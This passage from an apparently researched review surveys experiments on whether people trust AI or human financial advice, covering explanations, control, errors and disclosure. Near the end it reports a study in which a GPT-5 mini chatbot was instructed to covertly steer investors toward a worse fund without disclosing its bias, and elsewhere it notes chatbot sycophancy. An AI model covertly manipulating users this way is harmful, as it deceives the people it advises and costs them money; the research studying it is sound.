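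Kapadia and colleagues ruled out a simpler version of this problem, in which some participants rate everything generously, by comparing each person's answers with that person's own average. The links between ratings remained. This check does not catch someone who likes one piece of advice and rates it higher on every question, and the team warn against reading the links as causes. A causal test could add a plain account of the risks to half of the texts and compare trust in the two halves. The features that the team varied at random explain less than 14.8% of intended reliance, because that figure also includes self-reported familiarity.

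### Following an AI and choosing one

Other experiments have produced conflicting results on whether people accept less advice from an AI. *AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* (Merkle, 2025) reports three experiments in which 1,176 people received investment recommendations from either ChatGPT or a financial professional, with real payoffs. Participants followed ChatGPT's recommendations more often and were more satisfied with them. Because each adviser supplied its own recommendations, participants may have responded to what ChatGPT recommended or how it explained itself, rather than to the ChatGPT name.

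When participants could choose their adviser, most picked the human professional. Merkle attributes this to uncertainty about what AI can do, which only goes away when people see the recommendations. The preference for AI also weakened when participants watched their investments rise and fall, much as Dietvorst's participants became less favourable towards a model after seeing it make mistakes.

An earlier study led from the University of Auckland, Stradi and Verdickt's *Man vs. Machine* (2024), found the reverse. It included four experiments with 3,600 Americans. In the main one, 1,800 people with some investing experience predicted the next year's return on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. They then read a forecast of 5% and predicted again. The forecast's wording was almost identical for everyone except for its source, which was either analysts at the bank Goldman Sachs,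 the same analysts using AI tools, or "an advanced AI model".

On average, people closed about half the gap between their own prediction and the forecast. They closed less of it when the analysts had used AI, and they found the forecast from AI alone the least credible. Replacing the unnamed model with ChatGPT in a follow-up did not help. Goldman Sachs's reputation may explain part of the AI's disadvantage, since the AI alone had no famous name attached. But the analysts who used AI also had the Goldman Sachs name, and their forecast still had less influence.

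Verdickt reports in *Do people trust AI on financial decisions?* that women in the Auckland study were 7.5% more likely than men to trust the AI's advice, and that people who knew more about AI were 10.1% more willing to listen to it. Participants also trusted an AI more when they read that it used "ordinary least squares", a basic way of fitting a line to data, than when they read that it used "deep learning", although neither term indicates how accurate an AI's forecasts are.

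A 2021 University of Michigan study, described in the Erb Institute's *Will people take advice from AI to make important decisions?*, compared how people respond to advice about money and health. Participants imagined either having a tumour that might spread or owning a portfolio full of oil and gas companies that renewable energy firms might soon outperform. They chose between acting now and waiting a year, then received advice from a human expert or an AI. In both scenarios, they shifted further towards the human's advice than the AI's, and the difference was larger for health.

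Participants responded to the AI about the same way in the medical and financial settings, but their response to the human adviser differed. They also said they trusted medical professionals more than financial ones. The gap between responses to human and AI advice can therefore widen or narrow without any change in how people see AI.

### A romantic partner and an AI called Alex

*Simple anthropomorphism can make an AI advisor as trusted* (Dolan, 2026) describes four experiments in which Erik Hermann and Max Alberhasky compared a robo-adviser with a romantic partner. Participants, who were all in relationships in at least the first two experiments, imagined inheriting $10,000, chose between a riskier and a safer fund, and then received a recommendation to switch to the other one. In the first experiment, with 301 people, they were more willing to switch when the recommendation came from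 their partner than from the robo-adviser.

Hermann and Alberhasky measured cognitive trust, the belief that an adviser is competent and reliable, and affective trust, the feeling that the adviser cares about you. Affective trust better predicted whether people would follow the recommendation. That fits the comparison they chose, since a partner usually cares more about you than a fund manager does but knows less. As with Kapadia's ratings, though, the same people gave all the answers in one sitting.

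In the second experiment, some of the 298 participants heard from a robo-adviser named "Alex". They were about as willing to follow Alex as others were to follow their own partner, and more willing than those who heard from an unnamed robo-adviser. With roughly 100 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference between Alex and a partner. The evidence for the difference between the named and unnamed robo-advisers is stronger. The effect of the name is worrying because a name doesn't make software better at choosing funds. Hermann warned that such misplaced trust can lead people to rely too much on AI.

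In the last two experiments, people accepted a partner's recommendation about equally often whether or not the partner had used AI. The Auckland participants, however, had judged Goldman Sachs analysts less favourably for using it. Perhaps people pay analysts for their own judgement and expect a partner to look things up. Banks can give a human adviser the final say over AI advice. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025) tested this arrangement in a field experiment with real customers.

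### Stakes, payoffs, description and year

In an experiment by Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, participants decided on a real-money donation after talking to an AI chatbot, another person or nobody. They rated the AI as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human adviser, but also as more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to tell them what they wanted to hear. The AI also gave more facts and reasons. Yet donations did not differ between the groups.

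| Study | Human adviser | The AI | Real payoffs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, 2021 | Expert | "Advanced computer system" working without human supervision | No | People moved further towards the human |
| Stradi and Verdickt, 2024 | Goldman Sachs analysts | Unnamed advanced model, or ChatGPT | Small prizes | Human more credible |
| Merkle, 2025 | Financial professional | ChatGPT | Yes | People followed the AI more but chose the human |
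| Hermann and Alberhasky | Romantic partner | Robo-adviser, with or without a name | No | People preferred the partner, except to "Alex" |
| Kapadia and colleagues, 2026 | Text in a planner's style | Text in an AI style | No | Planner's style preferred; no penalty for the AI label |
| Maier and colleagues, 2026 | Another person in a chat | Chatbot | Yes | AI rated higher; same behaviour |

The year of a study probably affects its results. The Michigan participants judged an abstract computer system before ChatGPT existed, while participants in 2025 and 2026 had often used a chatbot. Among Kapadia's participants, 66% had used AI for personal finance at least once. In the experiments pooled by Zehnle and colleagues, aversion also shrank towards zero in recent years. But the studies in the table differ in several ways, so the table alone is not enough to determine how much of the change is due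 to time.

Real payoffs alone do not explain the split. Merkle's and Maier's experiments both used them, but participants relied more on AI in Merkle's and showed no difference in Maier's. Stradi and Verdickt also paid for accuracy, but only the five closest predictions won €50 each, a year later. That averages about 14 cents for each of the 1,800 participants, so they had some reason to predict carefully but very little to lose by ignoring a good forecast.

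There is even less evidence on stakes. In Kapadia's scenarios, people's concern that the advice could harm or mislead was 0.44 standard deviations higher when the stakes were high and 0.29 lower when the advice was easy to verify. However, each combination of stakes, uncertainty and verifiability had only one scenario, so other features of the scenarios, which covered topics such as graduate school and debt repayment, could explain these differences. The stakes also belonged to a fictional character, and no participant in any of these experiments risked their own pension or house deposit.

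Whether people prefer AI or human advice depends on how the AI is described and on the human alternative. A system that works "without human input or supervision" sounds riskier than ChatGPT, and a robo-adviser called Alex sounds friendlier than one without a name. People viewed the AI most favorably when the alternative was a stranger in a chat, and less favorably when it was a famous bank or a partner.

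Still, most of the results suggest that whether an adviser is an AI or a human matters most when people are choosing whom to ask. Once they have read the advice, the writing and the recommendation matter more. Merkle's participants chose the professional in advance but followed ChatGPT when they saw its recommendations. Kapadia's participants noticed the style of a text even without a label. In the Auckland experiments, adding an earnings estimate to the forecast raised people's expectations, whoever had made the forecast. For the saver with £10,000, this means that her view of AI may affect whether she opens the chatbot more than what she does with its answer.

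These experiments measure whether people accept advice, but show little about whether they rely on it appropriately. Kapadia's team checked that each recommendation was sound and gave the same one in every style, so participants never had to spot bad advice. The S&P 500 forecast was a reasonable guess, but nobody could know at the time how accurate it was, so a participant who moved less towards it because an AI had made it may have lost nothing.

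### Correcting false beliefs about money

People often hold mistaken beliefs about money, and for these, researchers know which way good advice should move them. *Breaking Bad Financial Habits* (Ross, So and Lo, 2026) tested whether a chatbot can correct such beliefs. Participants rated their agreement with statements from −100 to 100. In the first of three studies, they talked to a chatbot about the financial misconception they held most strongly and about a strongly held opinion with no right answer. Belief in the misconception fell by about 30 points more than belief in the opinion, and a clear correction remained ten days later. Participants mostly moved towards neutral rather than coming to reject the misconception.

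That chatbot was instructed to change people's minds. In the second study, Ross and colleagues assigned some participants to such a chatbot and others to one instructed only to discuss the belief. A third group wrote down their own reasons for the belief, and a fourth did an unrelated task. Compared with the unrelated task, the persuading chatbot reduced belief by about 49 points. Neither the discussing chatbot nor writing down reasons made a detectable difference on average.

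Ross and colleagues counted a belief as entrenched if the person moved at least five points towards it. That happened to 10.8% of people after the unrelated task, about 20% after writing down their reasons, and 27.6% after discussing the belief with the chatbot. Since the average belief barely changed, other people must have moved away from their misconceptions. The chatbot that tried to persuade people caused no extra entrenchment.

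One reason may be that the underlying model did not answer consistently. Ross and colleagues asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, whether it agreed with ten correct statements about finance and ten matching misconceptions, repeating each question five times. On average, it agreed with several of the misconceptions, and its answers to the same statement sometimes switched between agreement and disagreement. Newer models may be more consistent, but the study did not test them.

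By default, a general-purpose chatbot has no instruction to look for its user's financial mistakes. Someone who tells it that shares are just gambling may get a polite discussion and could leave more convinced. In Zaino's *AI Financial Advisors and the Surprising Ways We Put Trust in AI*, Eric So, one of the researchers, said that an off-the-shelf model did little more than a text box asking people to reflect on their belief. He partly blamed sycophancy. A user could ask the chatbot to argue against her plan, but she would first have to suspect that the plan was wrong.

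The third study varied how advanced the explanations were. Explanations at the participant's own level of financial knowledge reduced belief by 54 points. Explanations well below that level reduced it by 29 points less, and people found the chatbot less competent and less convincing. Explanations well above the participant's level reduced belief about as much as matched ones. So to change someone's belief, the chatbot has to seem knowledgeable to that person.

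In the first study, participants with less financial knowledge changed their minds more and generally found the chatbot more credible. They had the most to gain from a correction, but they would also be the easiest to persuade with a chatbot built to sell a bad fund. The studies included no human adviser, so they cannot show that an AI corrects people better than a person would. Ross and colleagues measured what participants believed, but not what they later did with their money.

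### Telling an AI what is embarrassing

An adviser can only work with what the client reveals. In another set of experiments, So worked with Abigail Sussman and Fiona Yang to test whether people would rather tell an AI than a person about something embarrassing. Vereckey's *Clients prefer AI to human advisers when the details are embarrassing* describes one experiment in which 965 participants imagined a problem such as a large credit card debt. Some read that the cause was unavoidable medical bills, and others that it was frivolous spending. Most of the first group preferred to explain the problem to a person, while most of the second preferred an AI.

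This happened even though participants generally considered human advisers more competent. In another experiment, with 744 people, the researchers varied how embarrassing the problem was and how skilled each adviser appeared. People's choice shifted to the AI when either the problem was embarrassing enough or the AI seemed skilled enough. The researchers conclude that people weigh an adviser's skill against the risk that the adviser will think badly of them. This trade-off also helps explain why British people who sought debt advice were so much more likely to use AI than those choosing a current account, although another reason could be that debt problems are more complex.

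In the third experiment, people described an embarrassing financial or technical problem of their own to either a human or an AI, and earned more for disclosing more. Two reviewers scored the answers. People tried to justify their behaviour to a human in 33% of cases and to an AI in 15%. Answers with fewer excuses may be franker, but they may also leave out facts an adviser needs, such as a recent job loss that explains overspending.

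The advantage disappears if people worry that a human will eventually read what they typed, So cautioned. Few people in the FCA's survey trusted AI tools with personal information, but someone can fear how a company will use her data and still find it easier to type about a gambling debt than to discuss it in person. If her bank owns the chatbot, though, she may be disclosing the debt to the firm that will decide on her next loan.

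## Experiments on explanations, assurances, control and mistakes

A provider has little influence over how people feel about AI in general, but it can attach a familiar name or a warning to its advice, give reasons, let customers adjust the answer, and explain itself after a bad result. Researchers have tested all of these, usually by giving everyone the same advice and varying only the addition. An addition that makes people accept more advice helps them only if it increases acceptance of good advice more than acceptance of bad advice, and few of the experiments can show whether it does.

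### A bank's name, a disclaimer and a human to call

Jonaityte (2026), in *Institutional Legitimacy as a Heuristic for Following Digital Financial Advice*, tested three assurances on 403 people recruited online in the European Union. Jonaityte recorded the hypotheses and planned analysis in advance (preregistration). Participants used sliders to divide a portfolio between cash, bonds and shares, and everyone saw the same recommended split. Some read that the adviser belonged to a bank and others that it was independent. About half of each group also saw a short disclaimer about the recommendation's limits.

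The main measure was the distance between a person's final portfolio and the recommended one, calculated by adding the differences in the three holdings. If the recommendation is 20% cash, 30% bonds and 50% shares, and someone chooses 30%, 30% and 40%, the distance is 20, although only 10% of the money is allocated differently. A distance of zero means the person accepted the recommendation exactly, or would have chosen it anyway.

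These results need strong caution because the paper is an unfinished draft. Its abstract calls the results simulated placeholders, but its methods section describes responses collected on 16 and 17 February 2026. The text and the tables also give different estimates of the same effect. On these provisional figures, the average distance was 32, and 30% of participants matched the recommendation exactly. Making the adviser independent changed the distance by −1.5 in one version (with a margin of error of about nine points) and −0.8 in the other (about seven points). The disclaimer changed it by −1.3, with a similar margin. Neither effect is distinguishable from zero, though an experiment of this size could miss an effect of a few points. Inattention probably doesn't explain the null result on the adviser's identity, because 93% of participants correctly recalled which kind of adviser they had.

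After the portfolio task, some participants read that every customer could reach a human for help, and others read that only wealthy customers could. Equal access scored 1.43 points higher on an index of fairness, legitimacy and inclusion, a very large gap, since one point is roughly one standard deviation. Because participants had already finished their portfolios, the experiment cannot show whether either rule would have changed how closely they followed the advice.

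None of the three assurances was a promise of compensation, which is closer to what people in the FCA's survey said they most wanted. The disclaimer covered only the limits of the recommendation. A statement that the bank earns money from what it recommends could have a different effect.

Disclaimers made little difference in a smaller experiment too. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, asked 52 people, most of them highly educated, to rate short texts about finance, medicine and AI. Some texts had no disclaimer, and others had one in small type, in bold or in a banner at the top. On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the disclaimer's influence on them at an average of 3.40 for the bold version and 3.12 for texts with no disclaimer at all. The differences between versions could easily be due to chance, and because people gave a middling score even when there was no disclaimer, the ratings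 probably reflect little more than a habit of choosing the middle of the scale.

In written comments, some of Todkar's participants took the warning on AI texts as a sign of honesty, and one said it made the AI seem aware of its limits, which increased their confidence. A few comments can't show how common this reaction is. If it is common, a provider could add a warning to protect itself and end up with customers who check less.

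### Explanations in a lemonade stand

Ben David, Resheff and Tron (2021), in *Explainable AI and Adoption of Financial Algorithmic Advisors*, tested explanations in a game about running a lemonade stand. Each of the 449 players did sums to earn 20 coins, worth two US cents each, and then ran the stand for 14 game days. Every morning they saw the price of lemons and a weather forecast that was right 80% of the time, and chose to make between one and ten cups. Customers wanted eight to ten cups on sunny days and at most two on rainy days, and unsold cups were wasted.

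From day 3, players received advice after making their own choice, and could either take it or keep their number. The advice was the same for everyone, but the wording came in five versions:

| Version | What the player read |
|---|---|
| Human expert | The human adviser recommends a number of cups |
| No explanation | The algorithm recommends a number of cups |
| General | Adds that the algorithm uses several years of data from lemonade stands |
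| Detailed | Also mentions the player's previous sales and market demand |
| Accuracy | General version, plus "with 90 percent certainty" |

On the first day of advice, 73% of players who read about the algorithm's 90% certainty took the advice, compared with an average of 57% in the other groups. Saying where the data came from made no detectable difference. The advice was then perfect for several days, and the share of players following it rose from 60% to 85.5% across all groups. By then players could see the results, and the explanations no longer helped. The group that had read about the 90% certainty followed the advice slightly less than the group given no explanation.

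On day 7 the forecast was sunny, the adviser recommended ten cups, and nobody bought any. Take-up fell to 61% the next day. It fell by 41% among players who had received no explanation, but by only 21% in the accuracy group and 16% in the detailed group. Players who had read "90 percent certainty" had reason to expect an occasional failure. The evidence that explanations limited the fall is modest, though. Take-up in the accuracy group had peaked at a lower level, and when Ben David and colleagues controlled for age, gender and attitudes, the explained groups' higher take-up on day 8 was significant only at the 10% level.

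Players also offered more for explained advice. When advice stopped being free, those who got no explanation offered an average of 1.0 coin for it (about two cents), while the other algorithm groups offered 1.8 (about three and a half cents).

Explanations therefore made the algorithm more acceptable at the start and perhaps after a failure, but none of them could help a player judge a particular recommendation. The accuracy label came closest, because it described how often the adviser was right, but it was the same on day 7 as on every other day. Taking the advice was nearly always wise in this game, so anything that led players to follow it more often also raised their earnings, but a provider of bad advice could use the same explanations.

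### Do explanations help people spot bad advice?

To answer this, an experiment has to include bad advice and record how often people follow it. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, did this with used cars. In their preregistered experiment, 240 people in Germany and Austria judged whether the asking prices of 16 cars were reasonable or too high. They saw photographs, technical details and the assessment of GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model. Three car experts had decided the right answers, and the researchers chose the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time.

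Some participants saw only the AI's overall verdict. Others also saw two separate verdicts, one based on the photographs and one on the technical details. Half of each group got a written explanation with every verdict. The percentages below show how often people followed the AI and how often they ended up right.

| What participants saw | Followed the AI when it was right | Followed the AI when it was wrong | Right in the end |
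|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | 68 | 56 | 62 |
| Overall and separate verdicts | 72 | 64 | 63 |
| Overall verdict with explanation | 72 | 60 | 64 |
| All three verdicts with explanations | 77 | 65 | 67 |

People were right more often with the fullest display, but only because they followed a mostly accurate AI more often. They followed both right and wrong advice about nine percentage points more often in the last row than in the first. If people reacted the same way to an AI that was right less than about half the time, the extra information would make their decisions worse. Every group would have done better by accepting all of the AI's advice, which was right 75% of the time.

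Separate verdicts made people more willing to follow both right and wrong advice. Explanations on their own did a little better. They raised the share of right advice that people followed from 70% to 75%, and the rise for wrong advice was small enough to be chance. But Mishra and colleagues found no significant difference between the two effects, so the experiment does not show that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

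The separate verdicts changed people's behaviour only when the verdicts agreed, although disagreement might have prompted a closer look. Participants seem to have treated agreement as confirmation, even though the researchers had made the AI equally accurate whether or not its verdicts agreed. The saver with £10,000 could make the same mistake if an AI told her that its analyses of her age and of her income both supported putting 60% in shares. Both analyses could be wrong because neither includes the car she wants to buy in March.

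People who are new to AI may be especially easy to persuade. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), an experiment outside finance, participants without AI experience who read a text explanation switched to the AI's suggestion almost as often when it was wrong (73.3% of cases) as when it was right (76.7%). Experienced users were generally harder to persuade, but bar charts misled them in 59% of cases, more often than any other kind of explanation.

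These results fit the wider research that Mishra and colleagues review. One meta-analysis they cite found that AI help improved people's performance and that explanations added no further improvement. They also cite work in which people's reliance depended more on whether they could verify a claim themselves, and an experiment in which inconsistencies in an explanation made people rely less on incorrect answers in particular.

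That suggests telling the two kinds of explanation apart by whether the saver can check them. She can't check "This portfolio suits a long-term investor like you." If the AI says "This split assumes you won't need more than £4,000 in the next five years", she knows the assumption is false, since the car costs £5,000. The second explanation might make her trust the AI less, but it would help her more. None of the experiments above tested this kind of explanation with money, so the benefit is a plausible guess.

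### A small say in the answer

People can also protect themselves from an adviser's errors by changing its answer. The researchers who named algorithm aversion tested this in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018). Participants predicted American school students' percentile ranks on a maths test and earned more for accuracy. They could use a statistical model, and everyone learned that its predictions were off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

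In the first study, 288 people in a university laboratory chose between the model and their own judgement for 20 predictions. Only 32% chose the model when they had to accept its answers as they were. The share was 76% when they could adjust each answer by up to 10 percentiles, and 73% when they could overrule 10 of the 20 answers.

The second study, with 816 people online, varied how much control they had:

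| Permitted adjustment | Chose the model | Average adjustment by those who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | – |
| Up to 2 percentiles | 68% | 1.3 |
| Up to 5 percentiles | 71% | 2.6 |
| Up to 10 percentiles | 71% | 5.0 |

Permission to adjust the model's predictions by up to two percentiles was almost as attractive as permission to adjust them by up to ten, though two percentiles is a trivial correction to a model that misses by 17.5. On average, people used only about half of the adjustment they were allowed. They seem to have wanted some influence over the result, and the amount hardly mattered. The effect also occurred with human predictions. In a further study with about 2,000 people, permission to adjust the answers raised the share choosing the algorithm from 46% to 69%, and the share choosing another person's predictions from 21% to 41%.

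A third study, with 818 people, looked at what happened after participants had used the model and learned how far its predictions had missed. In the second round, people who chose to adjust the model within 10 percentiles missed by 17.9 on average, and those who used its answers unchanged missed by 18.2, a difference that could be chance. People who chose to adjust it as much as they liked missed by 20.3, and those who relied on themselves missed by 24.5. The limited adjustments did not make the model noticeably more accurate, but they got people to use it, and the limit kept people from making its predictions worse. These groups chose their own methods, but a comparison by random assignment also favoured limited over free adjustment.

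Having some control also improved people's opinion of the model. In the second round, 30% of those who had been able to adjust it in the first chose to use it without changes, compared with 12% of those who had not.

The nearest equivalent in investing is the choice between the full-service and half-service robo-advisers that Breuer and colleagues distinguish. Half-service robo-advisers let customers change the portfolio. The 2018 results suggest that this option would attract more people, and that a narrow limit on changes would keep customers from doing much damage.

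Personal finance differs from the maths task in an important way. Participants in that task had the same nine facts about each student as the model, so they rarely had a good reason to overrule it. The 2018 paper notes that large adjustments can improve accuracy when people know something important that the algorithm does not. A saver almost always does, whether about the car, a shaky job or a parent who may need care. A slider that lets her move the share of her money in stocks by two percentage points could make her comfortable with a plan that needs changing by twenty. People may therefore accept financial advice when they have much less control than they need to make it suitable.

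Players of the lemonade game seemed to prefer giving up control. From day 11 they could press a button to let the adviser decide, without seeing its number or entering their own. Take-up, which counted both pressing the button and accepting the advice by hand, rose from 66% on day 10 to 94%. Ben David and colleagues think people were glad to avoid a decision and pass on the responsibility. They add that the low stakes may have made this easier.

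The two findings are compatible, because the players chose each morning whether to use the autopilot, so they gave up control over the number of cups for only a day at a time. They had also watched the adviser at work for over a week, whereas respondents to the FCA's survey, who were less willing to use an AI the more it did alone, had to imagine a product they had never tried. A spending cap or an approval step in a real product gives another kind of control, since it limits the AI's actions but leaves its advice unchanged.

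### After the adviser gets it wrong

Dietvorst and colleagues had found that people react more harshly to an algorithm's mistakes than to a human's. Han and Ko (2025), in *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory*, tested whether this also happens with investment advice, then looked for a way to restore trust. Their participants were South Korean adults aged 20 to 50 who had invested in funds.

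The first experiment, with 189 people, involved no mistakes. Everyone read the same fund recommendation, either from certified experts with more than ten years' experience or from an AI robo-adviser. On scales from 1 to 7, the AI scored higher than the experts on trust (4.79 against 4.44) and on intention to keep using the service (4.63 against 4.12). Whether the fund was risky or safe made no detectable difference. These participants, like those who followed ChatGPT in Merkle's experiments, showed no general reluctance to accept advice from an AI.

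In the second experiment, 294 people received three rounds of advice. The advice in the first round was good. In the second round, two-thirds of participants received a bad recommendation and then a message that their fund had lost money. Half of these people then read an explanation that mentioned falling biotech shares, rising global interest rates and too much money in one place. It also described the system's limits and offered guidance for later decisions. Everyone then completed the third round.

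A single error reduced trust sharply. In the second round, the group that received bad advice reported trust about 0.95 points lower than the other group on the seven-point scale. That gap was nearly three times the AI's advantage in trust over human experts in the first experiment. Satisfaction and intended use also fell.

The error did not reduce trust in the AI significantly more than trust in the human experts, so Han and Ko's comparison does not support their description of trust in AI as unusually sensitive to errors. In the lemonade game, the unexplained algorithm lost more users than the human expert after the failure, but only because about 16 percentage points more players had been taking its advice. Afterwards, about 55% of players in each group took the advice.

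The explanation is the only repair that Han and Ko tested, so the experiment cannot show how it compares with an apology, compensation or a human review. It is also doubtful that it worked. They report that people who read it regained more trust between the second and third rounds than those who did not. But the average scores at the beginning and end tell a different story:

| Group | Trust in round 1 | Trust in round 3 |
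|---|---|---|
| Good advice throughout | 4.60 | 4.88 |
| Bad advice, then explanation | 4.50 | 4.75 |
| Bad advice, no explanation | 4.55 | 4.73 |

The trust ratings of the two groups that received bad advice started within 0.05 points of each other and finished within 0.02. If the group given an explanation recovered more, it must have fallen further in the second round, when participants rated their trust before reading any explanation. That deeper fall could have been due to chance. An anonymous reviewer of Han and Ko's article similarly wrote that the third-round pattern suggests the explanation may not matter there. Trust recovered in both groups after one more round of advice.

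People with more financial knowledge lost more trust after the error and regained more later, although the effect was small. Han and Ko consider this a better response to evidence. They may be right, but one loss is weak evidence about an investment adviser, and participants could not tell whether the recommendation was careless or unlucky. The explanation did not help them tell, since a careless adviser could also blame biotech shares and interest rates.

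Lemonade players faced the same problem. A player who ignored the algorithm on day 7 and trusted the sunny forecast would probably have made eight to ten cups and lost almost as much, roughly ten cents. The algorithm had been right on four of its five days, but many players stopped using it, at least for a while, and missed further accurate advice.

### Trust after twenty minutes and after twenty years

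These experiments are useful for predicting how people will first respond to a new service, but they cover very little time. The lemonade game took an average of 13 minutes, and the used-car task 17. Players of the game received about a dozen pieces of advice, as many as a saver who reviews her investments once a year would get in twelve years. Even within those few minutes, the promise of 90% certainty helped on the first day of advice but no longer helped four days later, a change that an experiment with only one recommendation would have missed.

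In Han and Ko's experiment, trust was higher in the third round than in the first in all three groups, including those that had received bad advice, though the rise was only marginally significant in one of them. The researchers suggest that people may have become used to the format. The same could happen with a real service, in which case trust would grow with use even if the advice was bad. Three rounds in one sitting cannot show whether trust would keep growing for years or survive the loss of a house deposit. Han and Ko's participants chose imaginary investments, and the lemonade players could lose only cents.

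The results are also hard to combine because each study measured something different. Jonaityte measured the distance from a recommended portfolio, Ben David and colleagues counted clicks on a button, and Han and Ko collected ratings. *Trust in human–AI collaboration in finance*, a literature review by Mirabile, Corazza and Alonso-Moral (2026), reports that researchers across the field define and measure trust inconsistently.

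The most serious limitation is how participants learned about mistakes. The lemonade players saw their unsold cups the same day, and Han and Ko's investors were told in a message that their fund's performance was disappointing. Someone who pays too much for a fund gets no such message, and after ten years she may trust the adviser more than when she started.

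## Experiments with biased advice: whether people notice

In the used-car experiment, the bad advice came from the AI's own mistakes. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) reports a preregistered online experiment on investing in which some of the advice was deliberately bad. The 2,300 investors chose between two index funds, which copy a market index.

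### Two funds that copy the same index

Both funds copied the same index, so they differed only in their fees. One fee, β, came off every purchase. The other, α, was a percentage of the final value. Someone who invests x ends up with:

final value = (x − β) × (1 − α) × growth of the index

Both funds grow at the same rate, so growth can't change which one is ahead. Suppose fund A charges £1 per purchase and 3% at the end, while fund B charges £3 and 1%. Before any growth, someone who invests £50 has (50 − 1) × 0.97 = £47.53 in A and (50 − 3) × 0.99 = £46.53 in B. If the index doubles, she has £95.06 in A or £93.06 in B, and if it halves she is still better off in A. If she invests £200, she is better off in B, with £195.03 before growth compared with £193.03 in A. The funds tie when the amount invested, x, satisfies (x − 1) × 0.97 = (x − 3) × 0.99, which gives x = £100. B is therefore a dominated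 product for anyone investing less than £100, and A is dominated for anyone investing more.

A quick way to compare the funds is to express the purchase fee as a percentage of the sum invested and add it to the final fee. At £50 this gives 5% for A and 7% for B, and at £200 it gives 3.5% and 2.5%. The fund with the lower total is always the better one if the product of the two fees is the same for both funds, as it is here and was in the experiment.

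The investors received 100 units of play money in each of six periods, with 400 units worth £1. They decided how much to invest per period before they saw the exact fees. Fund A charged 2 units plus 9% of the investment, and fund B charged 6 units plus 3%, so A was better for anyone investing up to 66 units and B for everyone else. Because the investors had already fixed the amount, advice could affect only their choice of fund. Greubel and colleagues could also mark each choice right or wrong without knowing how the investor felt about risk.

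Of the 300 investors who chose without advice, 64% picked the better fund. Most of the mistakes came from people investing smaller sums. When fund B was better, 88% chose it, but when fund A was better, only 28% chose A, so most people picked B either way. Greubel and colleagues suggest that people may look for the lowest percentage fee, a sensible habit that fails when a fixed fee is large relative to the investment.

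### What the advice did

The other investors had to send at least one message to an adviser before choosing. For 600 of them, the adviser was a neutrally presented chatbot running on GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model. Another 600 used the same chatbot, presented as their bank's. Another 600 wrote to a participant acting as an adviser, and 200 wrote to a participant who reported working as a financial adviser.

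A random draw decided which fund each adviser would promote. The chatbot, GPT-5 mini, had instructions to steer undecided investors subtly towards that fund and never to mention that it favoured one. The human advisers earned £2.50 if the investor chose the fund they were promoting. When the researchers asked GPT-5 mini neutrally which fund was better, it answered correctly in 99% of 1,000 trials, so its bad advice was a result of the instructions.

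The table shows the percentage of investors who chose the better fund.

| Adviser | Adviser promoted the better fund | Adviser promoted the worse fund |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 87.2 | 34.4 |
| Bank's chatbot | 90.0 | 35.2 |
| Lay person | 80.1 | 48.8 |
| Professional adviser | 82.2 | 38.4 |
| No adviser | 63.7 | 63.7 |

The neutral chatbot raised the share of correct choices by 23.6 percentage points when it promoted the better fund and lowered it by 29.3 points when it promoted the worse one.

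Greubel and colleagues didn't ask investors for a first choice before the chat, so their data don't directly show relative AI reliance or self-reliance. The group without advice allows an estimate of both, assuming that advice pushed nobody away from the promoted fund. About 36% of investors would have chosen wrongly alone, and good advice from the chatbot corrected 65% of them (23.6 percentage points). About 64% would have chosen rightly alone, and bad advice misled 46% of them (29.3 points). By these estimates, people resisted bad advice more often than good advice. For lay human advisers, the estimates are 45% corrected and 23% misled.

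Professional advisers were better than lay advisers at selling the worse fund. The chatbot sold it slightly better than the professionals did, but the difference could be due to chance. The comparison is rough because that group had only 200 investors.

Differences in rated persuasiveness accounted for much of the chatbot's advantage over human advisers. Greubel and colleagues had GPT-5 mini score each conversation for persuasiveness from 1 to 9, without telling it which advisers were human. The AI's conversations averaged 6.2 and the human ones 4.7. A model may favour its own way of writing, but a second model from another company gave similar results. The chatbot also mentioned the fees more often than people did (in 91% of conversations against 81%), but this explained little of its advantage. Conversation length did not explain it either, since most investors sent a single message whoever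 was advising them.

The investors had very little to lose. Under the payment formula, choosing the worse fund cost them less than 9p on average, whatever sum they invested, and almost nothing if they invested close to 67 units. Some may have accepted the recommendation to save effort and might check more carefully with a pension, which is a reason to doubt that the effects would be the same size with real savings. The low stakes matter less for the comparison between chatbots and people, because they were the same for both.

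### How often the chatbot has to be right

These results give a way to ask whether access to a possibly biased chatbot is better than no advice. Let p be the share of conversations in which it promotes the better fund. On average it then changes the share of right choices by 23.6 × p − 29.3 × (1 − p) points. This is above zero when

p > 29.3 ÷ (23.6 + 29.3) ≈ 0.55

If these effects carried over to real choices, the chatbot would have to promote the better fund more than about 55% of the time to help people on average. The threshold is above half because, without advice, more people would have chosen correctly than incorrectly, so bad advice could change more choices than good advice could. The threshold is 58% using estimates that adjust for differences between the groups, and 52% for the bank's chatbot.

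An unbiased GPT-5 mini would easily clear this threshold on a two-fund puzzle, but that wouldn't show how accurate it is on real financial questions. A chatbot that always promotes the more expensive of two funds with identical holdings always recommends the worse fund, so its p is zero.

The threshold also varies a great deal between people. Where B was the better fund, investors chose correctly 88% of the time without advice. Good advice from the neutral chatbot raised that to 95% and bad advice cut it to 48%, so the chatbot had to be right about 84% of the time to help them. Where A was better, investors chose correctly 28% of the time without advice, 74% with good advice and 16% with bad advice, so a chatbot that was right 21% of the time would have been enough. Each of these groups had fewer than 200 people, so the thresholds are approximate. Even so, they suggest that a fairly unreliable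 adviser can help people who choose badly alone, while people who choose well need a very reliable one.

A bank might also promote one house fund to everybody. In the main treatments, 57% of investors were better off with B and 43% with A. Using the same figures, if a chatbot had always promoted B, about 61% of choices would have been right, against about 62% with no advice. A regulator who looked only at the average would see almost no effect, but the share of right choices would have risen slightly among investors suited to B and fallen from 28% to 16% among the others.

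### Satisfied with bad advice

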